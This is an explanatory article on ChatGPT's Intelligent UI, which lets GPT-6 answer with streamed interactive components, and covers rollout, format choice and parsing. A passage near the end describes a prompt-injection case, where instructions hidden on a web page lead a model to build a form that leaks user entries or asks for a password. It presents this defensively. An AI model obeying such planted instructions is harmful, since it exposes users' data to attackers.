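# How ChatGPT's Intelligent UI builds interactive answers with GPT-6

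## What Intelligent UI is and who can use it

Intelligent UI is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that lets the company's GPT-6 models answer with charts, maps, forms, buttons and small working tools as well as text. OpenAI began rolling it out on 7 October 2026. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an OpenAI demonstration that starts with a question about how a seven-speed bicycle works. ChatGPT replies with a diagram in the conversation, and when the user clicks a part, the diagram highlights it and explains what it does and how it works with the rest. Someone who only wants to understand the gears can start with them instead of following the order of a written explanation.

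"UI" is short for user interface, the part of a program that people see and operate. In its one-sentence summary of the launch, OpenAI promised visual content and interactive experiences that people can explore and use directly. The bicycle is something to explore, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give calculators, bill splitters and games as examples of things to use. Users don't have to ask for a visual or interactive answer, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 to judge when a visual layout helps. The model chooses the format itself and can still answer in plain text.

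GPT-6 is a family of language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. It can write a description of a button, but other software has to turn that description into a button that works. That software can include a compiler, which translates the description into code the app can run, and a renderer, which draws the result on the screen. The descriptions usually use components, which are ready-made interface parts such as sliders, charts and checklists. The fixed set of components available to the model is its component library.

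Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing each piece as the model writes it. Streaming suits prose better than interactive tools, because people can read an unfinished paragraph but can't do much with an unfinished calculator. GPT-6 can also start showing an answer before it has worked out the rest, because it can continue to think or use tools while it answers and add findings without another prompt.

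The last basic term is state, the information an interactive element stores, such as ticked boxes or numbers a user has entered. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Feature request*, apparently from August 2026, shows why it matters. The poster pointed out that ChatGPT could already write a workout plan around a person's goals, equipment and schedule, but that the user had to record each set by typing the weight, repetitions and level of pain into the chat. The poster wanted a workout card with fields to edit in place. Such a card is useful only if it keeps the entries for the first set when the user moves on to the second, which a paragraph of text can't do.

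The poster called what was missing generative UI and defined it as "interactive components generated dynamically from the conversation and the current task". Researchers and companies use the term for the general technique of having an AI model produce a user interface in response to a request. Intelligent UI is OpenAI's name for its version in ChatGPT.

### From apps inside chats to interfaces made for one question

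ChatGPT had interactive elements before October 2026. What changed over the preceding year was who decided what they looked like.

On 6 October 2025, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced third-party apps that run inside a conversation. McGuinness's *OpenAI Dev Day* gives the example of a user who asks for a playlist and gets Spotify in reply. An outside company designs the interface, and ChatGPT is meant to show it at the right moment. This works well where a company has a product to offer, but it does little for the many niche questions that no company has built an app for.

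In March 2026 OpenAI added interactive modules for more than 70 concepts in mathematics and science. OpenAI made these itself, and they were more closely tied to the substance of an answer than a music app is. But they covered a fixed set of topics, so a student whose question fell outside it still got text. In the same month Fidji Simo, who headed OpenAI's applications business, published an essay on moving ChatGPT to a "fully generative UI". The word "fully" implies that ChatGPT's UI was at most partly generative at the time.

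Flashcards followed on 22 September 2026 for all plans. A user names a topic or uploads notes, and ChatGPT makes a deck. The user taps a card to flip it, then taps a tick if they knew the answer or a cross to set the card aside for more practice. They can also shuffle the deck, which ChatGPT saves in their library. Unlike the March modules, flashcards can cover any topic, but their form is still fixed, so a deck on Portuguese verbs has the same buttons as one on the kidneys.

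None of these would have given the forum poster a workout card unless a developer had happened to build one. The October release was new because the model composes the interface to suit the question. If four friends want to split a restaurant bill and one of them didn't drink, GPT-6 can in principle put together a bill splitter that accounts for this, even if nobody at OpenAI foresaw the case. However, a model working from a component library can only arrange existing parts.

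Press reports tended to emphasize how Intelligent UI looks. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, described the launch in terms of more visual responses, which is accurate but understates the change, since chatbots could already produce pictures and tables. The headline in 虎嗅网 slightly overstates it by describing a chat box that turns into a generator of apps, though the article itself distinguishes generating an interface from carrying out a task. For example, a generated booking form can't make a booking unless it is connected to a booking system.

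### Plans, models and reasoning levels at launch

Intelligent UI belongs to one of ChatGPT's three areas. Chat is for ordinary conversation, Work is for longer jobs such as producing documents and spreadsheets, and Codex is for software development. OpenAI added two GPT-6 models to Work and Codex on 22 September. On 7 October, it made GPT-6 the default in Chat for paid users and did not change the models in Work and Codex.

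GPT-6 launched with three models: Astra, the flagship; Sol, which is cheaper to run; and Luna, a light model for very large volumes of traffic. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got Sol in Chat from 7 October. Free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan, were due to get Luna from the next day, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* reported on the arrival for free users. Huxiu says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and interprets the division of models as OpenAI's way to afford serving them, with the light model handling free traffic. Most people will never see these names in a conversation. OpenAI says in its help page for the Business plan that Sol appears in the Chat menu as "GPT-6".

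Whether an answer can be interactive also depends on the reasoning level, the setting for how much the model thinks before and while it answers. The levels run from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, and Intelligent UI works at all of them except Pro. The table combines the launch dates and models in the release notes with the levels for each plan in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help article that OpenAI revises every few weeks.

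| Plan | Start of rollout | Model at launch | Levels with Intelligent UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro | 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High |
| Business | 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High |
| Enterprise (subject to administrators' settings) | 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High |
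| Free and Go | 8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Instant |

Free and Go users can also choose Think, an option for harder questions. OpenAI does not specify in either document whether Think's answers can be interactive.

"Pro" is the name of both a subscription and a reasoning level. People on the Pro plan have Intelligent UI, like other paying users, but lose it when they choose the Pro level for a question. That level runs on Astra, the strongest model in Chat and the only one without interactive answers. OpenAI gives no reason for this in the release notes or the help article. It probably affects few answers, because Pro-level messages are limited and people are likely to save them for long, difficult questions. Business Standard, for instance, includes 15 a month, and Business Premium includes 50 a week.

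Some other conditions can leave a paying user with plain answers. Intelligent UI requires GPT-6, and OpenAI did not move users who had deliberately selected the older GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT may also switch to another available model when a user reaches a limit on thinking. If that model is from the GPT-5.6 family, interactive answers presumably stop until the limit resets. Intelligent UI has no quota of its own. It works on the web and in up-to-date mobile apps, but not in the older desktop apps for macOS and Windows, whose users OpenAI directs to the website.

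### The position in early December 2026

The largest change since the launch is a new model. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 has since been rolling out in Chat, where it takes over the levels from Instant to Extra High for users who choose "Latest" in the model menu. OpenAI has not stated outright that GPT-6.2 supports Intelligent UI. Its help article still says the feature is available with "GPT-6 at Instant through Extra High", the same wording it used at the end of October, before GPT-6.2 was in Chat. Most likely, "GPT-6" now includes GPT-6.2, since the new version occupies the same levels for the same subscribers and it would be strange for OpenAI to remove October's main new feature from the default model without saying so.

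The Pro level still lacks interactive answers. OpenAI's 16 October update to GPT-6 Pro brought faster responses, better use of tools and the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task, but did not add them. In December, Pro still runs on GPT-6 Astra, and there is no GPT-6.2 Pro in Chat. The Pro option is hidden while GPT-6.2 is selected, so users who want it have to go back through the menu to "6 Pro".

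OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of which model Free and Go users have. The release notes list GPT-6 Luna, while the help article lists GPT-5.6 Luna, from the previous generation, and describes GPT-6 as rolling out to "eligible paid accounts". Taken literally, the help article would mean that free users don't have Intelligent UI.

Outdated wording may explain some of this. OpenAI writes in the article that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming" the default for Free and Go, which fits a rollout from before GPT-6 reached Chat. But OpenAI has kept that sentence through every later revision, including one that added GPT-6.2. The dated launch entry is better evidence of what OpenAI released in October, and press reports agree with it. It doesn't show which Luna model free users are getting two months later, so a free user who hasn't seen an interactive answer may not have a problem with their account.

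Availability is clearer for paying users. As of early December, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers can get interactive answers in Chat at every level below Pro that their plan includes. Some subscribers may not have it yet, because OpenAI still describes both the feature and GPT-6.2 as rolling out. Enterprise administrators can also restrict which models their staff use.

OpenAI has changed the setting that reduces visual elements in ChatGPT's answers. By 12 October, five days after the launch, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for workplaces, already included advice on toning the feature down. In late November, users still did this by turning off a setting called "Layout and visuals". By early December, web users instead went to Settings, then Personalization, then "Visual answers", and chose "Simple". OpenAI warned with both versions that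 some visual elements may still appear, so neither brings back a text-only ChatGPT.

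## How GPT-6 chooses between text and an interactive answer

GPT-6, rather than the user, normally chooses the format of an answer, so ChatGPT needs a setting for fewer visual elements. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says it trained the model to decide what an answer should contain, how to lay it out, and whether to include visuals or interactive elements. It also trained the model to recognize when plain text is enough.

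GPT-6's choices of content and format depend on each other. It can't write a finished answer and then pick a format, because the format affects what it has to find out. One of OpenAI's launch examples was a map for a multi-day hike. A paragraph about the hike can explain why the second day is the hard one, and it could leave out the exact location of each overnight stop, which a map needs.

Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, told journalists that ChatGPT had mostly been a text interface, but that the most useful answers aren't just text (Сизов, 2026, *ChatGPT стає набагато візуальнішим завдяки запуску нового інтерфейсу*). Selvan was referring to learning and to everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a recipe. Taken literally, this would make a text-only answer second best most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with training a model to notice when text is enough.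 But Selvan was speaking at a product launch, so the remark probably reflects what OpenAI wanted to show off more than how often GPT-6 uses each format.

OpenAI was already working on a smaller version of this problem. In August 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model for paying users, to fit the level of detail to the question and avoid unnecessary formatting, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats*. In a text answer, unnecessary formatting is mostly headings and bullet points, which readers can ignore. A needless calculator is more of a nuisance because the reader has to operate it to get the answer.

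### How scoring can teach the choice

OpenAI says it evaluated GPT-6's interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness, but it hasn't said who or what evaluated them, or whether it used the results in training. Developers often teach this kind of judgment through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another model score them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

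Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. Suppose a model writes eight answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Six are a line of text and two are interactive maps. Graders give each text answer 9 out of 10 and each map 5, because the reader has to search the map for the capital's name. The average is 8, so each text answer is 1 point above average and each map is 3 points below. The training program then makes text a little more likely for this request and maps less likely.

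For a request to split a restaurant bill, the graders might give the six written answers 5 each and two calculators 9 each. The average is now 6, and the calculators are 3 points above it. After many such adjustments, the model tends to offer a calculator when a request involves several people, a sum of money and an undecided tip. It can apply this tendency to requests that never came up in training. Nobody has to write a rule such as "use a calculator if the user may want to change a number", but without a written rule, nobody can look up why the model made an odd choice.

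Scoring can train a model to account for how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a working calculator scores 9, a broken one 2 and a written answer 7. If calculators break with probability *p*, their average score is 9(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 9 − 7*p*. That is higher than 7 only when *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. A model that is worse at building calculators should therefore answer in text more often. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6 Luna, the lighter model, answers in text more often than Sol for this reason.

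To learn when to leave an interface out, the model needs scores for both an interface and a written answer to the same request. If graders look only at interfaces, scores for clarity, usefulness and completeness can't teach it this. For example, a map with Canberra clearly marked could get full marks for all three, even if text would give the user the city's name faster. Graders who reward completeness may also teach the model to add controls that users don't want, and those who glance at an answer without using it may prefer whichever one looks better.

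OpenAI hasn't published its scoring method, how often GPT-6 chooses each format, or how often it chooses the wrong one. A wrong choice would be hard to define, because two people can want different formats for the same question. But OpenAI could report how often people ask for plain text right after an interactive answer, or never touch its controls. Without such figures, outsiders can criticize individual answers but can't tell whether GPT-6 generally chooses well.

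### The published guidelines for outside developers

OpenAI's *UI guidelines* are the closest thing to public criteria, but they cover interfaces that outside developers add to ChatGPT through plugins. They are not GPT-6's rules, and OpenAI hasn't said that it used them in training. They suggest what the company considers a good reason to interrupt a conversation with an interface. OpenAI advises developers to use one only when visual interaction improves what the user is trying to do, then gives guidance on four ways of displaying it.

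| Display | When OpenAI recommends it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Card in the conversation | One action or decision, a small amount of structured data, or a self-contained tool such as an audio player | No more than two main actions; no tabs or scrolling inside the card |
| Carousel, a row of cards side by side | A short list of similar items with pictures, such as restaurants | Three to eight items, preferably with one action each |
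| Fullscreen | Work that won't fit in a card, such as exploring a map with pins or browsing property listings | Must work with ChatGPT's message box, which stays on the screen |
| Picture-in-picture, a floating window | Something that continues alongside the chat, such as a game or quiz | Must close when the session ends; few controls |

Most of the limits keep the interface small. OpenAI also tells developers not to duplicate ChatGPT's own functions inside a card, so a card shouldn't have its own box for follow-up questions. The text after a card shouldn't repeat what is in it. These are rules of thumb for human designers, and they aren't perfectly consistent. For example, OpenAI allows two lines of detail for a carousel item in one part of its guidance and three in another.

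They would be an incomplete guide for GPT-6 even if OpenAI had used them. A developer designs a hotel-booking card once, for a known purpose, and can test it before anyone sees it. GPT-6 has to choose between text and an interface for a question that may be new to it. The developer's card also appears only after ChatGPT has called the plugin, when the hardest part of that choice is already over.

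For accessibility, OpenAI advises developers to provide enough contrast between text and background, describe images in words, and let users enlarge the text without breaking the layout. An ordinary paragraph meets most of these requirements with little effort, but each new interface might fail to meet them. Text therefore has an advantage for some users, whatever their question.

### Six requests and the case for each format

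The judgments about the following six requests are analysis based on the developer guidelines and OpenAI's examples, not a record of what GPT-6 does.

If someone asks what time it is in Tokyo when it is 3 pm in London, text is the better first answer. A short sentence is the quickest way to say that it is midnight in December and 11 pm in the British summer. If the person is arranging a call, they may want to try other times, and a slider with both clocks would let them do that without asking again. But they haven't mentioned a call, so the slider can wait, perhaps with an offer to make one.

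A student might ask ChatGPT which of three laptops to buy for university. OpenAI says Intelligent UI can produce side-by-side comparisons, which suit this request fairly well. Price, weight, battery life, memory and screen size for three laptops make 15 values, which are tiresome to read in a paragraph. But the student asked which one to buy, and a table gives a trivial difference in weight as much space as a shortage of memory that would rule out video editing. GPT-6 can explain in a sentence which difference matters. The best answer is probably a recommendation with a simple table underneath. Three laptops are easy enough to scan without buttons for sorting and filtering, which would be useful for thirty.

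An interface is more useful when a plan contains an unknown quantity. Suppose someone needs £1,800 for a trip and asks how much to save each month, but hasn't decided when to go. A text answer can list a few options, such as £300 a month for six months, £200 for nine or £150 for twelve. But if the cost is uncertain too, five possible costs and five possible dates give 25 answers, which is too many to list usefully in text. A calculator with two fields covers every combination. ChatGPT could also ask when the trip is, which would be better if the person knows the date and forgot to mention it. A calculator is most useful to someone who is still deciding and wants to see how much they would need to save each month for each choice.

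Selvan gave the example of a college student who asks how an aircraft wing generates lift. Сизов reported that ChatGPT responded with a series of diagrams. Lift grows as the wing tilts up into the oncoming air, until the flow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls. With a slider for the angle, a student could find that point by experiment instead of only reading about it. But diagrams can make a mistake look convincing. Many drawings of wings imply that air going over the top must speed up to rejoin the air from below at the back edge, but nothing forces the two to meet. Text can explain this error. An interactive diagram is a good choice here if it comes with some explanation and GPT-6 gets the physics right, but text alone would be better than a wrong diagram.

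A sensitive subject is a reason for restraint, but it doesn't rule out every interactive element. For example, a parent might write that their own mother died last week and ask how to tell their six-year-old. Almost everything about this request favors text. The parent needs a few sentences they could say to the child, and buttons for the child's age and temperament would make the answer feel like a form. If the conversation moves on to registering the death and arranging a funeral, a checklist could help a tired person keep track of what they have done. In an emergency, a single button that calls a helpline may help more than several careful paragraphs.

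Finally, an ordinary text reply is enough for a tenant who wants a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, since the tenant will probably paste it into an email. An editable letter with separate fields for the names, address and amount would make it harder to send the letter with a placeholder still in it. It would also let the tenant change a word without asking ChatGPT to rewrite the whole letter. Either format is fine for one letter. But a separate box around every chapter can annoy someone writing a novel in ChatGPT, and users were complaining about that before Intelligent UI existed.

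### Complaints about formats nobody asked for

The earlier dispute was over two features for working on drafts. Canvas was an editor that opened beside the chat, and writing blocks are editable boxes within the chat. ChatGPT could put long text into either without being asked. In *Please Add an Option to Disable Automatic Canvas or Writing Blocks*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, skyonlyone complained that this sometimes happened even after they had explicitly asked for ordinary chat text. skyonlyone writes long fiction and uses the chat history to keep the story consistent, so text in a separate box is harder for them to review and continue.

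The post asked for a way to turn Canvas off globally or in individual conversations, and for better compliance with instructions such as "Do not use Canvas". Avinash, replying for OpenAI, agreed that an option to disable Canvas could be convenient and promised to pass the request to the product team.

Another user, LinYixiao, replied in Chinese with nearly the opposite complaint. LinYixiao said users could already turn Canvas off in the settings, and the real problem was that OpenAI had stopped supporting Canvas with GPT-5.5 in early June. This hurt writers who liked having the draft and the chat side by side. LinYixiao was also frustrated that OpenAI seemed to respond only to requests that fitted its existing design. Avinash promised to forward this complaint as well.

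A forum thread can't show how common either preference is. But these two writers used ChatGPT for similar work and wanted incompatible things. Better training alone couldn't have satisfied both, because the model would also have needed information about which of them it was writing for.

Other users wanted plain text for practical reasons. In another forum post, titled *Feature request*, oluap.castelo asked for a way to turn off writing blocks, partly because the browser lagged in long conversations with many interactive elements. Someone who replied agreed that a setting to show the same content as plain text would make sense. Intelligent UI could cause similar trouble because it gives ChatGPT more kinds of interactive elements to use, but OpenAI hasn't published anything about its effect on long chats.

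*ChatGPT has become too complicated, fragmented, and unpredictable* made a broader complaint. It accepted that ChatGPT would keep changing but asked that each new feature bring more control, including the option to hide features or use a simpler interface.

OpenAI had also run into trouble when ChatGPT suggested apps that users hadn't requested. A conversation about buying a house, for example, might bring up an interactive map from Zillow, a property site. Many of these suggestions looked like advertising. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI responded in December 2025 by saying it had fallen short and was looking at controls to let people reduce the suggestions or turn them off. A map is a reasonable way to show houses for sale, but people were annoyed because they hadn't asked for it and because it came from a company with something to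 sell. An interface that GPT-6 makes itself at least avoids the second problem, unless it leads to a product.

Complaints about Intelligent UI itself are hard to find, as are replies to them from OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that people are happy with it, because the rollout has been gradual and people who dislike visual answers may have reduced them in the settings without complaining. OpenAI evidently expected some users to want fewer visuals, since it provides that setting, but it hasn't said how many people use it.

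### How to steer the choice

The easiest way to get a particular format is to ask for it. A user can request a calculator with fields for cost and date, or an answer without charts, buttons or separate boxes. Being specific helps, since "plain text" could also mean text without headings or bold type. skyonlyone's experience suggests that these requests may not always work, but it involved earlier features, and OpenAI hasn't published a measure of how well GPT-6 follows requests about format.

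Web users can set a lasting preference by choosing "Simple" for visual answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* described earlier settings for more or fewer headings, lists and emojis, which OpenAI said affected only style and not what ChatGPT could do. The "Simple" setting may work in a similar way, as a preference that GPT-6 takes into account, since it doesn't guarantee an answer without visuals. It therefore gives people like skyonlyone only part of what they wanted. The setting is also general, so someone who likes calculators for budgeting but wants only prose for fiction will probably still have to ask in individual conversations.

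Some interfaces in ChatGPT come from plugins rather than Intelligent UI. Since 29 September, plugins have been able to include interactive panels and forms. ChatGPT automatically adds the app's name and icon to a plugin's card, so users can recognize it. OpenAI hasn't said that the "Simple" setting affects these cards, so someone who keeps seeing an unwanted card from a company may need to disconnect that company's plugin.

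Choosing the Pro reasoning level rules out interactive answers. The effect of the other levels is less clear. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider for how much thought goes into each response, but neither that announcement nor the October release notes link more thought to more interactive answers. With more time, a model could plan a more complicated tool or settle on a one-sentence answer.

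Company administrators have some control over whether staff get interactive answers. OpenAI's launch entry doesn't mention a separate switch for them, but an Enterprise administrator can presumably remove them by withholding GPT-6 in Chat. Staff would then lose its other improvements too.

Enterprise owners can give the whole workspace access to GPT-6.1 Sol, which is available in Work and Codex, or limit it to people with a particular role. If the same permissions apply to models in Chat, a company could give interactive answers to its analysts and withhold them from staff who handle sensitive cases. GPT-6 would still choose the format of each answer for people who have access.

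## How the interface is assembled while the model writes

When GPT-6 gives an interactive answer, it still writes only text. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Intelligent UI uses a compiler and a library of "native, streamable components". It hasn't published the format that the model writes for the compiler, so outsiders don't know what the text behind a slider in ChatGPT looks like.

A streamable component can appear before the model has finished describing it. OpenAI hasn't defined "native", but it probably means the components are part of ChatGPT's own apps. That would explain why Intelligent UI doesn't work in the older desktop apps, since an app can't draw a component it doesn't contain. A2UI (2025), an open specification for interfaces that AI models generate, uses "native" in much the same way. In A2UI, the model sends a general description of the interface, and the app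 draws it with its own buttons and text fields.

### From request to screen

Take the calculator for someone saving up for a trip. In ChatGPT, the process probably goes like this:

1. ChatGPT sends the model the request, together with the earlier conversation and OpenAI's instructions.
2. GPT-6 starts writing. Its ordinary sentences appear as text. When it gets to the calculator, it writes a description of the parts instead: a field for the cost, a field for the number of months, and a result.
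3. The compiler processes this description as it arrives. As soon as it can identify a component, it finds the matching part in the library and checks the values that the model has supplied.
4. The app draws the component, perhaps with a gap where a label or number will go.
5. The model writes more tokens, and the app fills the gaps until the calculator is complete.

OpenAI has confirmed the library and the compiler, but the order of the steps is an inference from similar systems. It is unclear whether the compiler runs on OpenAI's servers or on the user's device. OpenAI could fix a fault in a server-side compiler for everyone at once, while a compiler inside the mobile app might need an app store update.

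Streaming matters because descriptions can be long. At 60 tokens a second, a model needs ten seconds to write 600 tokens. If the app waited for the whole description, the user would see an empty space for those ten seconds. With streaming, the calculator's title could appear within the first second.

### OpenUI Lang as a documented analogue

OpenUI Lang is an open-source language for describing interfaces, made by Thesys, a company that sells tools for generative UI. Its published code shows in detail how software can assemble an interface while a model writes. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses OpenUI Lang or anything like it, so ChatGPT may work differently from what is described below.

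A developer using OpenUI first chooses a component library. OpenUI then generates a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt lists the available components and explains how to write them. The model replies in OpenUI Lang, and the app draws the interface as the reply comes in.

A table for the £1,800 trip could look like this:

```
root = Stack([heading, savings])
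heading = TextContent("Monthly savings", "large-heavy")
savings = Table(columns, amounts)
columns = [Col("Months", "number"), Col("Pounds a month", "number")]
amounts = [[6, 300], [9, 200], [12, 150]]
```

Each line names one part. `root` is the whole interface, a stack with the heading on top and the table below. The heading has text and a style. The table takes its column titles from `columns` and its numbers from `amounts`.

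OpenUI recommends that the model write the layout first, then the components, and the data last. LangChain, which makes software for building AI apps, explains in its documentation that this order lets the page's structure appear immediately. The user sees that a table is coming while the model is still writing its contents.

### Half-written lines and invalid parts

When the first line of the example arrives, neither `heading` nor `savings` exists yet. This would cause an error in many programming languages, but OpenUI's parser, the software that works out the structure of the text, lists the two names as unresolved references and continues. The user sees a placeholder until the missing part arrives, according to Remote OpenClaw's *OpenUI*, a copy of the project's instructions for AI coding assistants.

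A line can also break off in the middle. At some point the parser might have only this much of the second line:

```
heading = TextContent("Monthly sav
```

Lossless Group's *OpenUI*, a profile of the project that quotes its code, includes the function that deals with this. The function goes through the text one character at a time. It adds each opening bracket to a list, removes it when the matching bracket arrives, and keeps track of whether the text is inside quotation marks. When it runs out of characters, it closes whatever is still open:

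```
heading = TextContent("Monthly sav")
```

The parser can read the unfinished text once a closing quotation mark and bracket are added, so the heading "Monthly sav" appears on the screen. When more tokens arrive, the parser works from the model's longer text and the heading becomes "Monthly savings". The model doesn't have to correct anything, because the added characters were only temporary.

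An unfinished number is easier to misread than an unfinished word like "Monthly sav", which most people can see is incomplete. If a price of 1800 arrived as "180" and then "0", a table that updated with every token would briefly show a tenth of the price. A chart might change its scale and then change it back. An app could avoid this by waiting for a complete row before showing it, which would delay the row slightly. LangChain also warns that charts can crash if their data hasn't arrived.

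Actions also have to wait, because OpenUI Lang can describe a request to fetch a list or save an item, and a half-written request might run with information missing. Lynx, an app framework, has its own software for displaying OpenUI interfaces, which holds these requests back until the description is complete. A "Save" button could therefore appear several seconds before it works. Lynx also hides errors that the next few tokens may fix.

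Some errors remain after the model finishes writing. Suppose the model adds a thermometer to show how much the user has saved, but the library has no thermometer. Lynx doesn't draw components with unknown names, so the rest of the interface appears without it. If the component exists but the model gives it an unsuitable value, such as the word "many" where a number belongs, OpenUI drops the value or reports an error, depending on how the developer set up the checks. The developer can also send the errors back to the model for another attempt.

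Language models sometimes invent names, so the model may ask for a component that isn't in the library. Lossless Group claims that this can never happen because the prompt doesn't mention such components, but the app still has to check the names. The check keeps an invented component off the screen, but the user may not realize that anything is missing. Losing a decorative thermometer would be harmless, but losing the box with a recipe's allergy warning would be serious.

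The parser also can't tell whether an answer is right. If the table showed that saving for nine months required £20 a month instead of £200, all the brackets would match and both values would be numbers, so the parser would accept the mistake. OpenUI Lang adds a smaller risk because it identifies values by position instead of by label. A model that put two names in the wrong order could swap the buyer and seller on a receipt without causing an error.

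### How much a compact format saves

Leaving out the labels makes a description shorter. The usual alternative is JSON, a common text format for data, in which the heading might look like this:

```
{"component": "TextContent",
 "props": {"text": "Monthly savings", "style": "large-heavy"}}
```

When a model describes an interface in JSON, it has to write extra labels, quotation marks and brackets, so the user waits longer. Thesys used JSON in its first product. One of its engineers recalls, in a talk description on the technology events site Hasgeek, that JSON did well in demonstrations but caused trouble with complicated interfaces. The JSON was long and slow to produce, and the model sometimes had to start again because it was invalid.

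The benchmark in OpenUI's own GitHub repository, thesysdev/openui, measures the difference in length. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote seven interfaces in OpenUI Lang, once each. A program then converted them into other formats and counted the tokens. The table gives three of the seven results and the total, with the time each would take at the benchmark's assumed rate of 60 tokens a second.

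| Interface | OpenUI Lang | Vercel JSON-Render | Thesys C1 JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table | 148 tokens (2 s) | 340 tokens (6 s) | 357 tokens (6 s) |
| Contact form | 294 tokens (5 s) | 893 tokens (15 s) | 849 tokens (14 s) |
| Dashboard | 1,226 tokens (20 s) | 2,247 tokens (37 s) | 2,261 tokens (38 s) |
| All seven | 4,800 tokens (80 s) | 10,180 tokens (170 s) | 9,948 tokens (166 s) |

C1 is Thesys's earlier JSON format, and JSON-Render comes from Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers. OpenUI Lang needs about half as many tokens overall. It saves most on the contact form and least on the dashboard, perhaps because more of a dashboard is words and numbers, which take about the same number of tokens in any format.

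The benchmark is good evidence that OpenUI Lang is more compact, but the size of the saving is less certain. No model wrote the JSON versions, and a model might have described the same table more briefly. Some of the 357 tokens in the C1 file for the simple table may also be spaces and line breaks that a model could leave out, since that file takes up 59 lines and the OpenUI Lang file only five.

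The talk description overstates these results. It advertises 67.1% fewer tokens than JSON-Render, but that is the figure for the contact form, the best of the seven. The reduction across all seven is 52.8%. The description also claims "near-zero malformed output", which the benchmark can't show because a conversion program, not a model, produced the JSON.

The token counts also leave out the system prompt. In OpenUI's example chat app the prompt has about 19,000 characters, so the model reads far more text about the component library than it writes for a simple table. Reading costs less than writing, and a prompt that stays the same can be cached, so the provider can reuse its earlier work on the text. OpenAI says it has cut the cost of cached input to a tenth, 虎嗅网 reported at the launch of Intelligent UI. GPT-6 may not need such a long prompt, since OpenAI could have taught it the component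 library in training.

JSON remains workable. A later draft of A2UI still used it, and almost every programming language supports it. If OpenAI chose JSON for Intelligent UI, the interface descriptions would be longer but in a format developers know well. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-6 to write a custom format even shorter than OpenUI Lang.

### Components or a whole page of code

OpenUI Lang and JSON both describe how to arrange existing parts. A model can instead write the whole interface as a web page, with HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behavior. A system from Google does this.

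Using components is usually faster than having the model write the code itself. To put a slider in the savings calculator, the model might only need to write one line with a label, the lowest and highest values, and a starting point. The app already has the code that draws the slider and moves its handle. If the model used the browser's basic slider instead, it would have to write code to style it and update the result.

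A freely written page is also harder to use before it is finished. A browser can show part of a page while the rest is loading, but it can't run a script until the whole script has arrived. The user may see a complete calculator whose slider does nothing because the model is still writing the code behind it.

With a component library, a button looks and works the same from one answer to the next. If it is hard to read in dark mode or doesn't work with a screen reader, the company can fix it once for every future answer. When the model writes each page freely, it can repeat the same mistake with every new button. A library doesn't guarantee a clear interface, though, because the model can still use too many buttons or put them in a confusing order.

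The safety advantage comes from keeping the model's output separate from the app's code. Suppose ChatGPT reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions for AI models. If the model can write any code, those instructions might cause it to make a form that secretly sends the user's entries elsewhere. If the model can only choose components and fill in their values, as in OpenUI, it can't add the code to do this.

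Even with a component library, the model could still be tricked into making an innocent-looking form that asks for a password. The library also can't make it safe to connect an interface to other systems. 虎嗅网 warned that a model's mistake could then lead to a real action, and that companies would need to control what such an interface can access. Developers who let the model write its own code can run it in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to everything else. This is much safer, as long as the sandbox has no gaps.

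Free code can produce a wider range of interfaces than a component library. OpenUI's chat library has more than 60 components, which is plenty for forms, tables and charts. But someone learning how a lock works needs to see the pins rise as a key slides in, and the library is unlikely to have a component for that. The model would have to use a simpler diagram or explain the lock in words.

OpenAI's examples suggest that its library is more flexible than a set of buttons and charts. The library probably has no ready-made component for the seven-speed bicycle in OpenAI's demonstration, and games vary even more. It might contain a drawing component that accepts any shapes and labels, or one that runs small pieces of code. Either would let GPT-6 make more things, but running code would bring back some of the safety problems that components avoid. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses either method.

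Components seem the better choice for most ChatGPT requests. A bill splitter doesn't need a new kind of button, and people will want it to appear quickly and work the first time. Free code makes more sense when unusual behavior is the point of the answer, as with the lock.

### Answering before the thinking is finished

A fast compiler doesn't help until the model has written something for it to process. Reasoning models have generally done most of their thinking before writing the answer, but GPT-6 can pause partway through an answer to think or use a tool.

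The model's thinking also consists of tokens, but ChatGPT keeps them out of the answer. OpenAI hasn't explained how GPT-6 switches between thinking and answering. In one simple method, the model would label each stretch of text as thinking, answer or tool request, and the app would show only the answer.

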